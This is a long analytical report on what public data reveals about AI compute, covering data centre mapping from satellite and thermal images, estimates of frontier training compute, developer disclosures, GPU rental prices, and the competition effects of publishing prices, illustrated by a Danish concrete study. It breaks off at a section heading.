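Company disclosures matter as much as images in this record. When SpaceX filed to list its shares, it described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips using roughly 210 megawatts. Epoch AI takes the 210 megawatts to be server power and multiplies it by 1.14, which gives the 239 megawatts in the table. As a check, the images showed that chillers able to support about 200 megawatts were in place by September 2025.

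The June figure is less certain. The filing described at least 220,000 more GB300s as the next phase of expansion, and Epoch AI counted them as installed because the site appeared to have enough cooling and power. Epoch AI estimates that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900, both somewhat below the 946 it lists.

The hub listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts throughout September 2026, and a version from 27 November still showed that figure (Epoch AI). Three days later the figure was 1,246 megawatts. No site adds 300 megawatts of chips in three days, so the jump came when Epoch AI updated its figure, and the capacity had probably been growing for weeks or months. A graph of the hub's figures can therefore mislead readers about short-term growth.

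The hub's forecasts have a mixed record. When the hub launched, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of total facility power in February 2026, but its later estimates put the date between April and June. It expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to pass one gigawatt in May, but at the end of November Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power, or about 810 megawatts for the whole facility at the usual hyperscaler ratio of total to IT power. Epoch AI was more accurate about the size of Colossus 2, which it expected to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

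### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites, all in the United States. The sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimated to be around 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide by November 2025.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data centre hub covered 46 percent of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. A few days earlier, the hub listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The interval is wide partly because the total stock of chips is also an estimate. Coverage has clearly grown, but it could still be less than a third.

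Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest data centres and finds them more easily where local governments publish permits, so its hub is more likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts and sites in countries with few public records. Doubling the hub's total would give a reasonable guess at the world's AI compute but would not show accurately where it is.

### Checking company announcements

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that has long used satellite images to study nuclear sites, has also used them to check company statements about data centres. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building in the United Arab Emirates.

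Khazna announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the previous day shows disturbed ground. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the gap of about four months is hard to explain by wording alone. Khazna first said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said that the initial phase would be completed in December 2026.

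Images can also show whether a company follows its permits. An aerial photograph taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre. According to the federation, permits covered 15 at the time. xAI removed some turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

The study's author worked on Epoch AI's hub, so its support for Epoch AI's approach is not fully independent. The two projects differ mainly in their aims. Epoch AI estimates power and chip numbers from cooling equipment, while the federation considers images most useful for following construction and treats the power figures as approximations.

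### Looking for heat

Ordinary satellite images can show whether cooling equipment is installed, but not whether it is running. Thermal cameras can help because working chillers and substations give off heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal satellite images can show a site starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it.

SatVu sells such images, and it had no satellite in orbit when it made the claim in January 2026. Its sample image showed a cryptocurrency mine. The image came from an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, on 30 March 2026. The federation expects images this sharp to be useful for data centres, but its study didn't test any.

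Drones can take thermal pictures from much closer than satellites can. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units covering the roof were all cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, by contrast, count half of what appears to be the same building as delivered in October 2025, because images showed the chillers for that half in place. SynMax's flight suggests that chillers alone are weak evidence that a building is operating, so estimates that treat cooling capacity as working chips may count those chips too early.

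### The claim that 40 percent of projects are late

In April 2026 many news sites reported that about 40 percent of US data-centre projects faced delays. The figure comes from SynMax and first appeared in the Financial Times, in a report that PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* dates to 16 April. Delfineo (2026) summarises the finding more exactly, saying that almost 40 percent of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their completion dates by more than three months.

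Some later versions are worded less carefully. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes about 40 percent of 2026 "energy projects" as already behind schedule, which is a different claim from their being "at risk". Its examples appear to be data centres, so "energy projects" is probably just loose wording.

SynMax records when builders clear the land and put up the first structure, then predicts a finish date from how long similar projects took. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite images checked against permits, public statements and interviews, but SynMax says its own analysis uses none of these checks. The newspaper may have done them itself.

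This method works well when a project is far behind. At one site due to open on 30 June 2026, builders only began clearing land in March, and SynMax's middle estimate for its opening is December 2027. The method is weaker when a project is a few months late, because an experienced builder may beat the usual timetable.

The Financial Times described a 1.4-gigawatt Texas campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI and due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more likely. Oracle replied that every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and OpenAI and its partner SB Energy made similar statements.

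Both sides could be right if the companies were using private schedules with later dates than the public ones. The companies' published replies gave no dates for individual buildings, so they don't address the evidence from the images that nine of the ten buildings haven't been started, which means all ten can't be ready in nine months.

The data company Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity planned for that year showed no sign of construction. Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late.

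Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such figures include many projects that were never realistic. One developer announced a five-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. SemiAnalysis had never expected such projects in 2026, and its forecast for data centres that North American hyperscalers build themselves changed by only about 1 percent over six months. The objection is sound, although SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and a stable forecast can still be wrong.

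SynMax's 40 percent figure depends on which projects it counted. The article doesn't give the number of projects or weight them by size, so the figure doesn't show how much computing capacity will arrive late. If six experienced builders each finished 500 megawatts on time and four newcomers each missed their date for 100 megawatts, 40 percent of projects would be late, but only 12 percent of capacity. In June, SynMax reported that several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, and that about 4.5 gigawatts had been pushed back to late 2027.

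### What images leave out

Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a finished building. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that such images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Epoch AI's power estimates have mostly matched other evidence, which answers the part of this objection about power. The objection still holds for the number and type of chips, which Epoch AI has to infer from purchases or company statements.

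Images don't show how busy the chips are either. A thermal image might distinguish a building at full power from an empty one, but heat alone doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering users, since both produce it.

A data centre's users can change without any new construction. In August 2026 Epoch AI listed Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division as the users of Colossus 2. SynMax had reported in June that Google would rent 110,000 GPUs there for about $920 million a month until June 2029. The total of roughly $30 billion covers about 33 months, so Google's rental probably began around October 2026. Counting the whole site as SpaceX's own research capacity would be a large overestimate, and satellite images would not reveal the error.

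When a data centre holds AI chips but also runs ordinary cloud services, its cooling equipment doesn't show how the space is divided between them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, but a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips need more power in the same space.

### Are very large sites hard to hide?

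Epoch AI argues that very large sites are hard to hide because they need so much cooling equipment. Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a gigawatt site also needs as much power as a city, which limits where a company can build it. Construction takes a year or more and leaves traces in permits, equipment orders and workers' memories.

The hub is weaker evidence for this claim than it seems, because its researchers found most of their sites through announcements, reports or permit filings. A site whose owner had successfully hidden it would not be on the map. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings can look too ordinary.

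Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images can detect data centres only down to about 10 megawatts, which they calculate is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Odd for a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or hotel |
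| 100 | A few outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive |

The limit is based mainly on one test of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures of buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but four sites are too few to set the limit precisely. Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a picture, because a program that wrongly flags even one building in a thousand would produce a huge number of false alarms.

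A power company can see a steady demand of 10 megawatts in its records, but the records may not show whether it comes from a data centre, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. They suggest that the number of chips without a known owner, perhaps a million, sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is doubtful, because a government could order a well-known company to put some of its chips in a secret building.

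Governments might also build data centres underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train the most advanced models. Intelligence agencies have other ways to look for underground construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds satellite images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

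The claim is therefore convincing for a gigawatt site above ground, because its existence would be very hard to keep secret for long. The owner could still hide what the building is for, who uses it and how many chips are running. The claim doesn't extend to the same chips spread over many buildings. A hundred 10-megawatt sites would provide as much IT power as one gigawatt campus, and each site would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably identify.

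## What public data can say about frontier training runs

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. To estimate how much compute went into training one, an outsider can start with the number of chips at a data centre. The estimate depends just as much on the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, seldom publish any of these numbers.

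### Estimating from the hardware

Multiplying these four numbers gives the training compute. The share of peak speed achieved is called utilisation, but in the rental market utilisation means the share of chips rented out.

An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. If 100,000 of them run at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

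An outsider usually has a range for each factor rather than a single value. The ranges in this table are invented, and each row changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

| Factor | Range | Training compute (× 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 80,000 to 120,000 | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| Utilisation | 30 to 50 percent | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| Duration | 60 to 120 days | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| Type of arithmetic | 16-bit or 8-bit | 3.1 or 6.2 |

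The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ if the first three factors are all at the low end and 6.2 × 10²⁶, five times as much, if they are all at the high end. Independent errors partly cancel, so the likely range is narrower, about 1.8 to 4.6 × 10²⁶. Using 8-bit arithmetic could still double the total, because an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

Utilisation depends on the job as well as the hardware. Nvidia trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 chips and achieved 1,060 trillion operations per second on each, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). The rate was 1,258 trillion with passages of 8,000 tokens and fell to 883 trillion with passages of a million tokens. Nvidia was demonstrating its own software, so a months-long run with hardware failures would probably achieve a lower rate.

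The stage of training affects utilisation even more. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. Chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating these attempts, which uses them less efficiently. For Chinese developers' H800 chips, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent utilisation in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20 percent in the main text of its analysis and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. This discrepancy suggests that outsiders know little about utilisation at this stage.

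Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. In nine months, the 100,000 H100s in the example would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A training run can use more chips than one site holds. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so OpenAI trained it across several.

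### Grok 4, the best-documented large run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could make this estimate because xAI had been unusually open about its hardware. Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for about 102 days.

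At full 16-bit speed, that many chip-hours would produce 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57 percent utilisation, which is high. At 40 percent, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶, falling to 2.2 × 10²⁶ if half of the chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation. However, xAI may have used some 8-bit arithmetic, which would make 5 × 10²⁶ easier to reach. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements were often vague, and an error of a factor of two in either direction seems quite possible.

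Epoch AI also puts the run's cost at $490 million and its electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours. Both figures come from the same 246 million chip-hours as the estimate, so they can't be used to check it. A meter reading from the site would provide an independent check.

### Model size and training data

A second method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic that the model needs:

pre-training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

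Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards the total. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

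This method works well for open-weight models whose developers publish both numbers, although it leaves out reinforcement learning. Outsiders have to guess both numbers for closed models, and Anthropic recently showed how wrong those guesses can be.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

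Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates, revised his own in a reply to that post. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series of Claude models. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (78 × 10¹²) = about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter are more likely, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of his earlier estimate. His hardware estimate only halved, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he also now assumes 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. He based his estimate of model size partly on the profit margin Anthropic would earn at different sizes, but several combinations of size, price and efficiency fit the same margin.

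### How far to trust developers' statements

A developer knows its own training compute far better than outsiders do, but it chooses what to publish. McCandlish gave an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for "most" models without naming them, so the largest Claude models may well have exceeded it. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, probably did.

Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate their figures. xAI gained attention by sounding large, as Musk's early claim of a gigawatt at Colossus 2 suggests. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. But McCandlish defended the company's proposal to regulate models above 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes it less likely that the company chose the figure to avoid regulation.

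### Why performance is a poor guide to compute

Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, so analysts sometimes estimate training compute from benchmark scores. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders a way to test such estimates by publishing the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

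Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores differ by 22 points, mainly because OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but only the third-highest score, so ranking the models by benchmark score would give the wrong order for their pre-training.

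The loss itself is a better guide to pre-training compute, but better methods can lower it too. The start-up Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims to match the loss of DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Nobody has confirmed this, and Magic has a commercial interest in the result. If the claim is roughly right, applying DeepSeek's relation between loss and compute to Magic's model would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 50.

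OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes factors that could distort the curve, including a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens and the small amount of test data.

### GPT-5 and the estimates for 2026

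A company's computing capacity can grow without its training runs getting larger. OpenAI's earlier numbered models had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI has not confirmed the training compute for either model. Over the same year, the company's computing power roughly quadrupled and its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

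Epoch AI's explanation is that new reinforcement learning methods had made small models much better value. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training with the new methods gives about the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

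The case also shows that "training compute" has no fixed boundary. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, an analyst could reasonably count some of the large model's training compute in the smaller model's total, or leave it out. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's.

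Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. That prediction remains untested because OpenAI has published no FLOP totals, although its loss curve now extends to GPT-6.2. In May 2026, Epoch AI described data on closed frontier models since early 2025 as limited. Anthropic's upper limit is the newest solid figure. There appears to be no well-documented estimate for any particular closed model released in 2026, only informal guesses such as Nesov's.

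### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic gave the most detailed recent figures in its October 2026 IPO filing. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

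Final training runs are a small part of such budgets:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI calculated the shares for the two Chinese companies by converting FLOP to chip-hours and then to dollars, so the shares depend on its assumptions. If the true utilisation were half the assumed value, the shares would double. MiniMax's share also includes an uncertain estimate for its video models, and drops to about 12 percent without them.

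These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix failed jobs or wait for the next one.

Anthropic's two disclosures together suggest something similar. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $165 million at $2.35 an hour. The $5.93 billion would pay for about 36 such runs in six months. This comparison is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and pays prices that outsiders don't know. Still, most of the money must have gone to something other than final runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, such as experiments, internal use of Claude or a few larger models.

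### Would a large run show up in rental prices?

A developer that suddenly rented 100,000 chips on the open market would probably push the price up. The size of the effect depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price:

percentage rise in price ≈ percentage rise in demand ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose that customers rent a million H100s on short terms at $2.60 an hour and that the elasticities of supply and demand are both 0.5. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A 100,000-chip run would then raise demand by 10 percent and the hourly price by 26 cents. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs only about 32,500 H100s and would add 8 cents. Neither increase would stand out, because Ornn's H100 index rose 63 percent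 within a month in the spring of 2026.

Even this overstates the effect, because leading developers don't rent chips for one run at a time. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic contracts that end between 2029 and 2036. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments under their contracts, regardless of use. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and describes its compute as a single resource shared between all its work. If it moves 30,000 chips from experiments to a final run, it signs no new contract, so there is no new price to include in an index. The same is true when Google trains its models on chips it already owns.

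A training run could still affect prices indirectly. Anthropic buys short-term compute, usually at a higher unit cost, when demand exceeds its contracted capacity. If a run used chips that had been serving customers, the company might have to rent replacements quickly. But it would make the same purchases if customers used Claude more, so observers could not tell from a price rise which had happened.

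Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices in early 2026. This is the developers' total demand, for research, training and serving customers.

Developers don't publish the start dates of their large training runs, so nobody can check whether prices rise just after a run begins. Release dates are a poor substitute, because the main training is over by then and a popular new model brings in more users. The jumps in B200 prices that Tunguz linked to model releases are therefore more likely to reflect use of the new models than training.

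### Evidence of capacity and evidence of a run

This table shows how long each leading developer's whole fleet would need to perform the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. The fleet sizes are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, and the times assume 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Days, using the median |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 8 |
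| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) | 24 |

No developer would stop all its other work to do this, but any of the five could carry out such a run over a few months with a fraction of its chips. Evidence of capacity is therefore weak evidence about whether a run is under way. OpenAI has enough chips for a large run whether or not it is training one, so another image of a finished data centre hardly changes the probability that it is.

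Anthropic had the capacity for a large training run in 2026 but chose to wait. Its IPO filing disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Nesov, citing a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives January 2027 as the new date for a delayed pre-training run. The delay would have had little effect on satellite images or chip purchases.

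Developers can also release a model under a new name without a new large run, by continuing to train an existing base model or adding more reinforcement learning. According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's curve, pre-training changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. When a model does come from a new run, its release confirms the run only afterwards. Epoch AI assumes a gap of about one quarter between spending on R&D compute and the release of the resulting model.

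Direct evidence that a training run is happening has to come from inside the company, through a public statement, a leak, a confidential report to a regulator or an outside inspector. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing compute allocation as one of three measures, and the company plans to give embedded evaluators access to its internal data. The public may still not see what the evaluators see. The research group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

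## Arguments for publishing compute data, and the commercial objections

Developers and cloud companies usually gain from keeping compute data private, but this puts others at a disadvantage. Small companies negotiate rental prices without knowing what others pay, officials enforce export rules without knowing where the chips are, and residents near a data centre may not know how much water it uses. These groups need different data, so an argument for publishing one figure may not justify publishing another.

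### Bargaining power and cheaper loans

A neocloud has negotiated many contracts, while a small customer often knows only the few quotes it has received. In March 2026, the middle half of one-year H100 prices in the SemiAnalysis survey ran from $2.00 to $2.70 per GPU-hour. A start-up renting 64 chips would pay about $392,000 more a year at the higher price. If it were quoted $2.70, it could use the published range to bargain, though it would probably save less than the full difference because some of the more expensive contracts include better networks or service.

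Lenders have a similar problem. If a neocloud claims it can rent out 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour each, a bank that can't check the claim might assume $1.70 to be safe. The bank would then expect $14.9 million of rent a year instead of $20.6 million, and would lend less or charge more interest.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for a better financial market for compute to meet the needs of small customers. Most academics and many start-ups can't afford the long contracts that hyperscalers often require for large-scale compute. The plan cites the spot and forward markets for other commodities as a precedent.

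Index companies and exchanges emphasise financing more. Ornn's co-founder Wayne Nelms says the company wants to make financing AI "way more seamless", according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil*. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will invest about $7.6 trillion in compute, power and data centres between 2026 and 2031. If companies borrowed $1 trillion of that, an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower would save them $1 billion a year.

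These benefits depend on publishing the prices customers actually paid, sorted by chip, contract length and order size. Posted prices add less, because buyers can already look them up.

Ornn and the exchanges would earn money from the markets they recommend, and there appears to be no independent study of whether published prices have made compute cheaper for small buyers. The SemiAnalysis survey allows a crude test, because prices should move closer together if better information helps the customers who pay most. Silicon Data's index had been available since May 2025, but the gap between the top and bottom of the survey's price range was 29 percent of the midpoint in October 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026. However, five months is a short period, and the shortage of early 2026 could have hidden any improvement.

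Knowing the market price is also of little use when there are no chips to rent. According to the newsletter article *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, neoclouds build large clusters only after a big laboratory commits for at least three years, and almost no capacity is left for university researchers. If futures made lenders willing to fund clusters without such a commitment, neoclouds could rent to smaller customers, but nobody has yet shown that lenders would do this.

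### How published prices can help sellers

Sellers can use published prices too. Suppose two neoclouds each rent out 10,000 H100s at $2.60 an hour and have some idle chips. Running a chip costs 20 cents an hour, so each company earns $17.5 million a month before other costs. One of them secretly offers $2.40, attracts customers for another 2,000 chips and earns $1.75 million a month more. When its rival finds out and matches the price, both companies go back to renting out 10,000 chips, and each earns $1.46 million a month less than at the start.

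| Time before the rival matches the discount | Effect on the first company's earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | +$12.3 million |
| 3 months | −$16.6 million |
| 1 month | −$23.1 million |

Economists have recognised since a 1964 article by George Stigler that sellers can keep prices high together only if they quickly notice when one of them undercuts the rest. The discount is profitable only if it stays secret for long enough. The sellers don't need an explicit agreement, because expecting rivals to match a discount may be enough to deter a seller from offering one.

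The danger is greatest when sellers have idle chips. In early 2026 many neoclouds had none, so they had little reason to offer discounts, secret or public.

### The Danish concrete experiment

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examines the effect of a Danish competition authority's decision in October 1993 to publish the prices individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers had public price lists but gave customers large, confidential discounts, averaging about 25 to 30 percent. The authority expected builders to use the new information to shop around and push prices down.

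It collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. For each plant it published the list price, the average price paid and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months late. Prices of the two grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

The clearest change was around Aarhus, Denmark. The authority released January's prices on 8 April 1994 and April's prices on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four main plants near the city jumped by 20 to 25 percent and stayed near that level. Variation in prices between plants fell from up to 30 percent around the mean early in the period to 2 to 4 percent by the end, and the largest discounts disappeared.

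Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the rise in reported prices. Concrete production grew by almost 20 percent in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. A shortage of capacity was unlikely, because plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity in 1987, when production was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994. Wages were flat and the price of cement fell. The average value of all Danish concrete, including grades and plants outside the scheme, did not rise with the reported prices.

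The evidence is good but not conclusive. The authority refused to share its data from before 1994, so the economists could not check whether prices in January 1994 were unusually low after the recession. They also had no comparable region where prices were not published. Aarhus and its surroundings made up about 70 percent of the national price index, so the national increase was largely local. The authority stopped publishing in 1996 after concluding that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

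Two earlier studies of American railways similarly concluded that freight rates rose because Congress had required railways to disclose terms of their grain contracts.

### How far the result applies to compute

The market for very large contracts is the closest match. Few hyperscalers can supply them, prices are private, and the same companies compete for customers repeatedly. Requiring each hyperscaler to publish what its customers actually pay would closely resemble the Danish scheme and could well raise prices. The railway evidence is also relevant, because railways sell capacity they can't store and often negotiate privately with their customers.

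Short-term rental from neoclouds is less like the concrete market. A lorry can normally carry fresh concrete only about 20 miles, so the four Aarhus plants, which had three owners, made nearly all the local sales. Customers can often rent chips in another state or country, and CF Benchmarks alone lists 15 providers. New sellers such as SpaceX also keep arriving to compete with neoclouds.

Large orders also make coordination harder, because a neocloud that wins a five-year contract with a secret discount keeps the income even if its rivals cut their prices a month later. In the invented example above, by contrast, the first company's gain disappeared as soon as its rival matched the price.

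The effect of publishing prices depends as much on how they are published as on the market. Danish sellers could see exactly which rival had cut its price, whereas a rental index combines sellers' prices. If an index has few contributors, however, they may still be able to work out what a rival charges. For example, if two sellers contribute equally to an index, a seller that charges $2.60 and sees an average of $2.50 knows that its rival charges $2.40. Index publishers therefore need enough contributors to protect competition as well as to prevent manipulation.

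Coverage matters for the same reason. In Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half of the plants, prices rose much less than in Aarhus.

A short delay in publication would give little protection. The Danish concrete figures were usually three months old, and a compute rental contract lasts far longer than a concrete order, so a contract price would still be useful to rivals after three months.

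More accurate price data can weaken competition. Albaek and colleagues suggest that the concrete companies could not have relied on reporting their own prices to their trade association, because a company offering secret discounts would have had a reason to lie. Invoices solved this problem by showing what each company had charged. Verified prices would also make a compute index more reliable for hedgers, but if publishers named the sellers, they would help those sellers police one another's prices.

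The CFTC asks whether a compute futures market would change what providers disclose about utilisation and committed capacity. A cloud company that traded futures would have a new reason to hide those figures, because it could profit from knowing about a coming shortage before anyone else. A futures market could therefore improve public data on prices but make public data on quantities worse.

### Warning of new capabilities and checking exports

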